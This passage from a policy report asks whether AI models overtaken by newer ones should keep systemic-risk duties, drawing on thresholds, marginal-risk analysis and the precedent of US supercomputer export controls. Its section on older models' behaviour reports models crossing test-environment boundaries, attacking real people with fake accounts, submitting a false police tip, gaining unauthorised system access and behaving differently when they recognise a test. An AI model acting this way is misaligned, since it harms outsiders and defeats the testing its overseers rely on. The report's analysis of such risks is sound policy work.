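A benchmark of 1,829 published vulnerabilities supports both sides of the argument. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, rediscovered 81.3%. A defender with the better model would find about 150 more flaws than an attacker with the weaker one. But the weaker model still found nearly 1,500, and each is useful to an attacker on any unpatched system.

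How much the fixes reduce harm depends on whether attackers can find the targets that haven't installed them. Suppose three in four targets install the fixes and become immune to anything Model A can do. Attackers who choose targets at random succeed once in 1,000 attempts, so the 40 successful attacks a year fall to ten. Attackers who can pick out the remaining targets still succeed four times in 1,000, so the total stays at 40.

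Better models help defenders less in biology than in software. A better model may help researchers design a vaccine, but testing, manufacturing and distributing it still takes far longer than updating a browser. The premise that a rival's release leaves defences unchanged is therefore close to true for pathogens, though too strong for well-maintained software.

### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

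If harm depends on what a model enables, the law could tie duties to a capability threshold, which is a defined dangerous ability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from compute and risk thresholds, and gives each a different role. The last column of the table applies this distinction to Model A, assuming that the thresholds stay fixed.

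| Threshold | What it measures | Its job | Effect on Model A when rivals overtake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | A first filter for closer scrutiny and some precautions | None |
| Capability | What the model can do | The main trigger for further safety measures | None |
| Risk | The likelihood and severity of harm | The ideal test, but estimates are still too unreliable to settle decisions | Model A may drop below the threshold if the new models help defenders |

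Risk thresholds are common in other industries. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can estimate an AI model's risk that precisely. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

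In this procedure, a company or regulator decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how an ability could lead to harm, and works out the level of ability above which the risk would exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is ten successful intrusions a year and attackers make 10,000 attempts. The threshold is then a success rate of one in 1,000, and Model A's rate is four times that. If better defences later cut its rate by three quarters, Model A would meet the limit and could lose its systemic-risk status, but its developer would have to show that the defences work.

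Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues point out that the company still has an incentive to produce a low estimate. The developer of an old model also has to contend with the fact that testers can demonstrate a dangerous ability much more easily than they can prove its absence. Heim and Koessler warn that capability evaluations may therefore miss many dangerous abilities. If a model fails to help with a weapon, the testers may only have asked in the wrong way.

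### How a company treats models above its thresholds

Anthropic's own rules include capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could replace the experts whose scarcity is the main obstacle to developing new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, places Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and, with some uncertainty, below CB-2.

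Neither description compares the model with others, so by their wording Mythos 5.1 still had CB-1 capabilities after Mythos 5.2 overtook it two months later. Anthropic seems to have applied the same logic to its safeguards, since it released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

Anthropic does give its newest models more attention. The chapter on misaligned AI in its *Risk Report* (2026) covers models other than Mythos 5 and "Model 2" in a separate section near the end. This division is reasonable, and it keeps the older models within the assessment. The report also records changes to two thresholds, for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. A company can therefore move a model across a threshold by rewriting it. If the EU based systemic-risk status on capability thresholds, it would need to set them itself.

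Older models also have a part in Anthropic's safeguards. When Fable blocks a risky request, the company has Opus 4.8 answer it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology, according to Pogorelec. Anthropic presumably considers these models safe enough for the task because they are less capable, not because they are older. But they therefore receive the requests that look most dangerous. If the company stopped testing them because it had better models, it would leave part of its safety system untested.

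### How an old model gains abilities

A capability threshold can also cover a model that was below it at release, because people keep finding ways to get more out of existing models. The figure used earlier, that such techniques can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute, goes back to Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published results and sorted the techniques into five types:

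- tool use, such as giving the model a web browser;
- prompting methods, which are better ways of wording or structuring a request;
- scaffolding around the model;
- solution selection, in which the model produces several answers and a person or program chooses the best;
- data generation, which produces better material for further training.

These techniques help with different tasks, so Davidson and colleagues compared them by estimating the "compute-equivalent gain" of each, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a model trained with C operations performs as well with a new tool as a model trained with 5C operations does without it, the gain is five. Most of the techniques had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20.

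The improvements are cheap. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on selected examples, typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. Model A's original training would have cost about $28 million in computing, so fine-tuning it would typically cost less than $280,000. Many people other than the developer could afford that if they had the weights or if the developer sold fine-tuning as a service. Better prompts and tools may cost almost nothing, and they don't change the model's compute total under the law.

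Solution selection shows how more computation at the time of use can help. Suppose Model A finds a working attack on a certain kind of software in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

An attacker can test each result, so the 19 failures may use little more than computing time. A model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. The method also works less well where checking an answer is slow and expensive, such as when someone has to make a chemical in a laboratory.

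Davidson and colleagues published their estimates before developers began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so the range may not fit today's techniques. DeepSeek-R1 is a more recent example. It scored badly in Hobbhahn and colleagues' study because of a limit on answer length, and anyone who allowed longer answers would have had a far more capable tool.

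Heim and Koessler expect such gains to raise a model's absolute ability much more than its rank. The next table shows both effects if the largest training run grows fivefold a year and a new technique with a fivefold gain works equally well on every model.

| | Model A | Largest training run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 4×10^25 | 4×10^25 | 1 |
| Two years later, without the technique | 4×10^25 | 1×10^27 | 25 |
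| Two years later, with the technique | equivalent to 2×10^26 | equivalent to 5×10^27 | 25 |

Suppose a dangerous ability appears at the equivalent of 10^26 operations. Model A lacks it at release but gains it two years later through a technique that leaves the gap between Model A and the leading model unchanged. A regulator that looked only at relative position would remove Model A's systemic-risk status just as it became dangerous.

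That example assumes the ability depends smoothly on compute, and real abilities are less regular. It still supports Heim and Koessler's suggestion that developers periodically repeat capability evaluations on improved versions of a model. They don't think every small change needs a new evaluation. For an overtaken model, a yearly test with current tools would be a modest version of this.

### Whether older models behave worse

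A model's danger also depends on what it does when nobody asks it to cause harm. Developers learn from experience how to train models to stay within their instructions, so an overtaken model may exceed its instructions more often than its successors do. Pogorelec writes that in tests Anthropic reported in November 2026, Mythos 5 crossed the boundary of its test environment in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. The later model was also better at finding software flaws.

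Some of that improvement may come from newer models recognising tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures on this. Researchers found internal signs that a model had recognised a test, and that this had shaped a concrete choice, in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic said little about how much this recognition changed the models' behaviour, so it is unknown how much of the drop from 39% would carry over to ordinary use.

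In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But they disagree on whether newer models did better because of improved training or because of test awareness.

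*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

Newer models are not always better behaved. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to the older Opus 4.8 in its behaviour tests, though this doesn't show that older models are generally worse. Mythos 5 also remained highly capable after its successors overtook it, which undermines the assumption that a model becomes a smaller concern once its developer has a better one.

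Small models can cause trouble too. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

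The case shows that a model far behind the frontier can affect outsiders if it has access to the live internet, and that its developer may not notice for more than two months. It also shows the limits of a good test result. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the same model scored perfectly on Anthropic's test of agentic misalignment, which checks for behaviour such as blackmail.

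One case can't show how often this happens, or whether a newer model would have done the same with the same task. The instructions were partly to blame. They prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The false tip, which ended up in a spam folder, is also far from a systemic risk and probably wouldn't count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

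A less publicised case is better evidence for keeping some duties. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, in which the company found a fourth incident in August 2026. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no others as serious. This suggests that such incidents are rare in testing. But the company learned what an older version had done only because it searched past transcripts, and a developer with no remaining duties for a model has less reason to do that.

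### Reach as a separate ground

An outclassed model may still have the most users. Its developer may keep it as the free default, or popular products may run on it. People often don't know which model they are using, so they won't leave just because a better one exists. The company decides when to move them, and may move them all at once or wait years.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, treats wide reach as a risk in its own right. It focuses mainly on bias. For example, a model might tend to argue against AI regulation when asked about it. The effect on one person may be trivial, but across millions of users it could shift public opinion. The model needs only to be reasonably capable and very popular. Röttger and colleagues think this kind of harm is less severe than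 the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but almost certainly happening already.

They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, for example by typing questions into a chatbot. Reading an article that somebody wrote with the model doesn't count, because on that definition nearly every internet user would be within reach of every major model. Each company that offers a model, including one that hosts somebody else's, would report three figures a month:

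- registered users who sent the model more than a set number of requests;
- for services without registration, internet addresses that did so;
- customers who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model.

The regulator would then add up the figures for each model. Suppose Model A has 3 million monthly users in its developer's own app, and a travel company serves another 1.5 million through the API. The developer sees the travel company as a single API customer, so the developer's figures alone would miss a third of the total. If the travel company also reports its users, the regulator gets about 4.5 million, with a little double counting.

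Röttger and colleagues suggest two thresholds but leave the numbers open, because there is very little public information about how many people use any given model. A company would start reporting once it had thousands of users, which they expect to cover hundreds of companies. Reach would become relevant to a model's status only once it had millions of users. They would collect reports for several months before setting the figures. The second threshold is far more demanding than the 10,000 business users in Annex XIII, though the two count different things.

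Under the proposal, the regulator would reassess reach regularly, perhaps every month, and a model could lose its systemic-risk status if enough people stopped using it to bring it below the threshold. Newer models would affect an older model's status only to the extent that they drew users away from it. The regulator would first have to decide whether to count versions of a model separately. Röttger and colleagues count users of a specific version, such as the GPT-4o of 6 August 2024, while the Commission treats versions from the same large training run as one model. Separate counting would let a developer spread 4.5 million users over five versions and stay below a million on each.

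Some of the duties also fit poorly with risks that come from a model's reach. Röttger and colleagues reviewed a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and found that adversarial testing and protection of the weights mainly address frontier capabilities. Thieves who steal a popular but mediocre model gain little. Other duties, such as documenting risks and ways to reduce them, could cover political or racial bias just as well. But Article 55 imposes all four duties on every model in the class, so a developer whose model stays there only because it is popular must do some work of little use. They also warn that a test based on reach could burden more companies and distract from the most dangerous models. An overtaken model's reach is a good reason to keep monitoring it, but not a strong reason to impose every duty that applies to a new model.

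### The risk of covering ordinary software

The most serious objection to a fixed capability threshold is that more and more developers cross it as costs fall, and old models never drop back below it. If a regulator had set the threshold in 2020 at GPT-3's general ability, it would now be supervising free software that runs on a laptop. The same could happen with a threshold set at Model A's level.

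This objection is decisive against a threshold for general ability, but weaker against one for a specific danger. If the writing assistant in a word processor could help an untrained person make a known chemical weapon, it would be dangerous however ordinary its price and popularity. Most office software doesn't need that ability, and its developers could try to leave it out, for example by removing the relevant material from the training data.

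Even then, the threshold may be too strict. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies mostly ask whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how likely that is. The harm may be unlikely because attackers lack access to the model or because society has improved its defences. A regulator should therefore raise the threshold when there is evidence that an ability has become less harmful. Never doing so would equate capability with risk, which is the same kind of mistake as judging risk by rank.

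The objection also remains strong on remedies. Thousands of small companies can't all run state-of-the-art adversarial tests, and an evaluation unit of 36 people couldn't check the results if they did. A regulator could reserve the full duties for models that pose the greatest risk and ask less of the others, such as incident reports. It could also release any developer that shows its model lacks the dangerous ability. That would be fairer than release by rank, but it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability, and the small developers the exemption should help are the least able to pay for the tests.

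## Whether a capability that is widely available still needs controlling

A single secret model can overtake Model A while Model A's abilities are still rare. If nine other companies instead release models exactly as good as Model A, it is still tied for most capable, but anyone its developer turns away can go to nine other companies.

The developer can then argue, without relying on Model A's rank, that controlling it achieves nothing because people can do the same harm without it. This is true of Model A taken alone, but the other nine developers can make the same argument about their own models.

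### Assessing marginal risk in six steps

The argument is about marginal risk, or what a model adds to the risk from other available tools. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method for assessing how much models with downloadable weights add to the risk of deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Other researchers had shown that such models could give accurate information about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. But the same information was on the internet, so this finding alone didn't show that the models had made anyone more dangerous.

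The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues tried out on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws. | Individuals and online groups target people they know or public figures. |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers have long had automated tools for this. | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist. One bot produced over 100,000 images. |
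| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies layer their security and pay people to report flaws. | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices. |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models. | Users can tune a model to one person, and non-experts can then use it. Victims have already suffered harm. |
| 5. Ask how easily new defences could work | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. | Stopping the spread of the models is not feasible, though sites can remove versions made for this purpose. |
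| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models don't upset the balance. | People will go on misusing models that are already out. |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies were incomplete. On their own, those six couldn't show that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

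The conclusion about software flaws dates from early 2024 and needs redoing. The best models can now rediscover most of a large set of published vulnerabilities, which casts doubt on the assumption that better models won't upset the balance. A finding of low marginal risk therefore needs a date, as a benchmark ranking does.

A regulator could apply the six steps to Model A by asking what it adds to everything else people can get. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The second gap matters less for a model people have used for two years than for a new one. The method also leaves open what "everything else" should include. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, some hypothetical, and the choice can affect the result more than any measurement.

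### From an academic method to US policy

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) used marginal risk as the basis of its July 2024 report on downloadable models. The report's *Background* chapter sets three conditions for a risk to count as marginal. The risk must be greater for models with downloadable weights than for similar closed models. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology and from less powerful AI. Finally, it must come from future releases and add to the risk from models already out, because nobody can recall published weights.

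Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and several civil-society groups all supported this approach in their comments to the agency. GitHub used it to argue that the evidence of marginal risk didn't justify government restrictions, and Databricks used it to argue that developers should be free to publish weights even at the frontier. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* recommends that the government not restrict downloadable models for now, but gather evidence and keep the option of restricting some later.

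NTIA wanted to avoid stricter rules for open models than for equally risky alternatives, but it also denied that "it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe systems exist. That warning is sensible but hard to reconcile with the third condition. Once enough unsafe models are available, the next one adds no further risk, so the agency's own test gives no reason to object to it.

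By then, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, had already restated the six steps in full. The idea has since spread beyond the debate about publishing weights. In 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar test for deciding how to respond to a competitor's release.

### Ten equal models

Suppose criminals attempt some kind of harm 10,000 times a year. Without AI, 1% of the attempts succeed. With Model A or any of nine equally capable models, 2% succeed. The models therefore raise the number of successes from 100 to 200 a year.

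If a regulator makes Model A's developer block the criminals, they switch to one of the other nine models and still succeed 200 times. Model A's marginal risk relative to the other nine is therefore zero, and the same is true of each of the others. But if the regulator gets all ten developers to block them, the criminals succeed only 100 times, so the ten models together double the harm.

Model A was released first, so at its release it accounted for all 100 extra successes. Each of the other nine models added none when it came out, because Model A was already available. Two years later, Model A adds none either, because the other nine are available. A regulator that reviewed models one by one, judging each against the rest, would then have no reason to control any of them, though the harm would be the same as when Model A was the only one.

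The regulator can avoid this by choosing a different baseline and asking what would happen if it released every model of that ability, rather than Model A alone. The regulator can act on the answer because the law binds all ten developers at once, whereas a single company controls only its own model. "Everyone else offers this too" is therefore a weak objection to the law, which also covers the other developers.

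The objection is much stronger if one of the ten models has downloadable weights. Users can remove that model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and its developer can't see what they do with it. If every criminal can run the downloaded model, there will be 200 successes a year even if the other nine developers control their models. In practice, some criminals will lack the skill or the hardware. If three in four can run it, there will be 175 successes a year (150 from those using the model and 25 from the rest), so controlling the other nine models prevents 25 a year instead of 100. That might still be worthwhile if the harm is a deadly attack, but probably isn't if it is spam.

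The example also shows why a regulator can't just count models with similar scores. If Model A is the downloadable one and the other nine have safeguards that work, Model A accounts for nearly the whole increase, even though all ten are equally capable.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread with a simple model of training costs. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price and speed of chips. Those operations produce a model with performance

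p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_a depends on the training methods. Chips and methods both improve over time, so the same money buys more performance each year. The fall in costs can be dramatic. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93% accuracy, and in 2021 it cost $5.

This has two effects. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The *performance effect* is that everyone, including the richest companies, can reach a higher level with the same money. A rough calculation for Model A shows both. It assumes, as before, that training methods become three times as efficient each year and that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

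| Years after Model A | Cost of training its equal | What $28 million buys, in FLOP with Model A's methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $28 million | 4×10^25 |
| 2 | $1.6 million | 7×10^26 |
| 4 | $92,000 | 1.2×10^28 |

After two years, a small company can train a model like Model A, and after four years a well-off individual can. Meanwhile, a company that never increased its budget would be training far more capable models than Model A. In reality, the largest companies have raised their budgets faster than others, which widens their lead.

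Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the models of the biggest spenders and then spread. They therefore want governments to watch those spenders closely and to prepare for the capabilities becoming common. The biggest spenders can lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so further spending hardly improves accuracy and smaller developers catch up.

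### The current speed of spread

Most people who want Model A's abilities will pay to use somebody else's model or download one instead of training their own. Paying and downloading are both faster than the table suggests.

Roodman and Bye (2026), summarizing Epoch AI research in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price of using AI to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA-diamond, a test of expert science questions, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If prices fall 13-fold a year, an attack that needs $100,000 worth of AI would need about $7,700 worth a year later and under $600 worth after two years. The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches the score, at 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to about 4.7-fold a year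 two years later.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of price declines ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that quality-adjusted prices only about halved each year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because newer models generate so much more text while they reason. Excluding benchmarks flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training, changed Zhu's yearly rate by a factor of about 1.6.

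Part of the gap comes from what the two studies measure. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu followed posted prices across the market. An attacker can choose the cheapest model, so the 13-fold figure seems more relevant to short questions, such as how to make a poison. Breaking into a company's network is a long task, and its cost may have fallen much less. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) describes Epoch AI's five benchmarks as covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them measures hacking.

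The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. In a May analysis, Epoch AI found that the lag in general capability had averaged four months since January 2026. The lag was longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American downloadable model was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

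If Model A followed these averages, a downloadable model would match its general ability around July 2026 and its hacking ability by about October. Epoch AI estimates that models that run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less, so people could have an equivalent at home by March 2027. Model A's abilities would therefore probably be common well before about August 2027, when its training compute would fall more than an order of magnitude behind that of the largest training run.

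These lags are averages over many tasks, however, so a model that matches another's overall score may not match it in every dangerous field. A developer that relies on the availability argument should have to show that an equivalent exists for each dangerous ability and that people can use it.

### Whether spread makes an old capability more dangerous

The spread of a capability can increase the total harm it causes while reducing each model's marginal risk. In the ten-model example, suppose that lower prices triple the number of attempts to 30,000 a year. If 2% still succeed, there are 600 successes, up from 200. To get back to 200, defenders would have to cut the success rate to 0.67%, which is lower than the 1% that criminals managed without any AI. Model A's marginal risk is zero throughout, so its developer's claim would be true even though the number of successes had tripled.

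The risk of the worst harms may depend mostly on whether the capability reaches the rare person who would use it to cause them. If one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths, a group of 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a group of 10 million would include about ten.

The spread of a capability also helps defenders, who get the same tools and more time to adapt. Newer models can help them too, as they did with Firefox, but Pilz and colleagues point out that this depends on the leaders staying ahead and on defence being feasible in that field. Even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model.

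Where attackers have the advantage, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling other things that an attacker needs, such as laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. These controls work equally well whichever of the ten models the attacker used, regardless of when it came out. If they are in place before the capability becomes common, they are a better response than restricting Model A alone. If they aren't, there is a case for keeping controls on all ten models to gain time, as long as none of them can be downloaded.

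### When a company relaxes because a rival has

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks from its models. The clause says "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would still keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's.

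OpenAI presented the clause as a response to shifts among the leading developers. A reasonable argument for it is that if a dangerous service is already on sale elsewhere, OpenAI's safeguards prevent little harm and may send customers to the less careful company.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework came out. The problem, in the ten-model example, is that if all ten developers had the same clause, one careless release could lead the other nine to relax their safeguards in turn. Each could honestly conclude that its own change made no meaningful difference to the overall risk. The promise to stay more protective would slow the decline, but the others would still be measuring their safeguards against those of the least careful company.

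A release by one rival is also not the same as wide availability. The rival might repair its safeguards after a public outcry, or a government might force it to. Once OpenAI had relaxed its own rules, the rival would face less pressure to make those repairs, and two services would need fixing instead of one. The public announcement is the most useful of the four conditions, because regulators would learn from it that somebody had released a dangerous system and that they needed to act quickly.

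OpenAI may have changed the clause since 2025. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The Commission needs such a clause less than a company does. If a rival sells a comparable model in the EU without safeguards, the Commission can enforce Article 55 against the rival instead of excusing Model A's developer. Export-control authorities in some cases lift a restriction when foreign buyers can get an equivalent elsewhere. The Commission's position is closer to theirs only if it cannot act against the rival model.

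### Which duties lose their point

Some of the four duties in Article 55 remain useful even when the Commission can't regulate the equivalent models. Protecting Model A's weights loses most of its value once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, because a thief would gain almost nothing by stealing them. But if all ten equivalents are closed, this duty is as important as ever, because a single theft could release the first uncontrolled copy and undo the work of all ten developers.

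Testing is still useful when many models share a capability, but it becomes repetitive. If the developer of one of ten similar models shows that the model can find a certain kind of flaw in power-grid software, defenders have most of the information they need about the other nine. Ten full sets of tests would add too little to justify the effort, and the Commission could reasonably accept a shared evaluation for models that have been shown to be similar.

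Incident reports keep more of their value, because the availability argument applies mainly to misuse. A criminal who can't use Model A can choose another model, but if a fault in Model A makes a hospital's software fail, the fault remains and other hospitals remain unaware of it, even with nine similar models available. Only Model A's developer is likely to see that several customers have reported the same problem.

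## Export controls that were lifted as comparable technology spread

The United States has restricted exports of powerful computers since the 1940s, because other countries could use them to design weapons or break codes. Ordinary computers kept catching up with the restricted ones. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the performance limit on exports because the company's workstations now exceeded it. Over the next nine years, the government raised the limit nearly a thousandfold. These increases are the closest precedent for removing Model A's systemic-risk status because newer models have overtaken it.

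### From a list of machines to a speed limit

In 1984, the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer exports jointly. For seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government. A rule that covers the top ten AI models would also rely on a ranking. The two governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary.

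In 1991, a published limit of 195 MTOPS replaced the list. MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second, so it measures a computer's speed, not a total like training compute. The table shows how the limit rose. From 1996 on, the figures apply to exports to countries such as Russia and China.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
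| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| By the end of 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Two more changes followed, in July 1999 and February 2000. From February 1994 to January 2002, the limit doubled about every 14 months on average.

The licensing threshold also depended on the buyer's country. In August 2000 it was set at 45,000 MTOPS for a group of countries that the US government considered less of a concern, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002). Exports to Japan and most of Western Europe needed no licence.

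### The two-bound method

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace bargaining over the limit with a method that anyone could repeat. The controls rested on three premises: some important military tasks need powerful computers, hostile countries have the skills to carry out those tasks, and governments can control the computers effectively. Goodman and colleagues looked for a range of limits for which all three premises were true.

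The lower bound of the range is the speed below which export controls fail in practice. A small, cheap computer that many dealers sell by the thousand is almost impossible to track. In mid-1995, Goodman and colleagues put this bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, allowing up to two years after a computer's introduction for its market to mature.

The upper bound comes from the least demanding important military task that needs a computer faster than the lower bound. The researchers found one group of research and development tasks starting at about 7,000 MTOPS, and another, including military weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, starting at about 10,000. A limit above 7,000 would have let other countries buy the computers needed for the first group.

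Goodman and colleagues also forecast the lower bound, which shows what happens when it passes a group of tasks:

| Date | Lower bound | Next group of tasks | Workable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000–5,000 | 7,000 | 5,000–7,000 |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 7,500–10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Neither of the two groups | None, unless other important tasks need more |

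Once ordinary computers reach 7,500 MTOPS, controls can no longer keep anyone from tasks that need 7,000, but they can still restrict tasks that need 10,000. When no important task needs more power than ordinary computers have, no limit works, and Goodman and colleagues conclude that the government must then question the whole policy. They wanted it to keep a list of the tasks that still needed controllable computers and delete each one when ordinary computers could do it. The list would be the basic justification for the controls.

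The method combines a relative lower bound, which moves as technology spreads, with an absolute upper bound, which depends on what a particular task requires. The lower bound follows the computers that anyone can get, so the fastest computer in the world does not affect it.

Whether Model A should stay under control depends on what downloadable models can do, not on whether newer models have overtaken it. Suppose a regulator measures hacking skill on a scale where Model A scores 85, attacking a power grid requires 80, and the best downloadable model scores 60. Model A should stay under control, even if ten closed models score 120. Once a downloadable model reaches 80, controlling Model A no longer keeps that attack out of reach, even if Model A is still the best model in the world.

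Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, judged the controls still viable but much weaker than before. High-performance computers had many military uses, but by the end of the 1990s it had become difficult to name ones that were extremely important, that hostile countries would probably pursue, and that would suffer badly without computers the government could still control.

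### Weak evidence for raising the limit

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, thought the evidence for raising the limit was poor. In *Export Controls* (1998), it examined the January 1996 change, for which the 1995 Stanford study had been a key source. GAO objected that the study had no data showing that computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. It also found the study's thresholds vague, because the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anything from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues also hadn't assessed what hostile countries could do with the computers, though this was part of their assignment. Goodman replied that the government didn't collect the data.

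GAO found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated sales abroad, that Japan and Germany had their own export controls, and that Russia was 3 to 10 years behind in developing computers. It concluded that countries such as Russia and China could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from other sources without restrictions. By then the number of US export licences had fallen from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, and 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Two and a half years after the change in export controls, the Department of Energy finished its study of how such computers could help foreign nuclear programmes.

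The Commerce Department replied that availability from foreign suppliers was an outdated Cold War concept in a global market, and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. GAO pointed out that Commerce had told Congress in March 1998 that effective controls depend on setting control levels above what is available from foreign suppliers. GAO asked for the research behind Commerce's view of military uses and received none.

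The dispute continued with the January 2002 increase. By then the law required the president to report to Congress on whether other countries sold computers between the old and new limits, what military uses those computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. Using a prediction from the industry, which had asked for the increase, the president's report named ten companies that would sell computers of about 190,000 MTOPS by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them, Unisys, was making such a computer in May.

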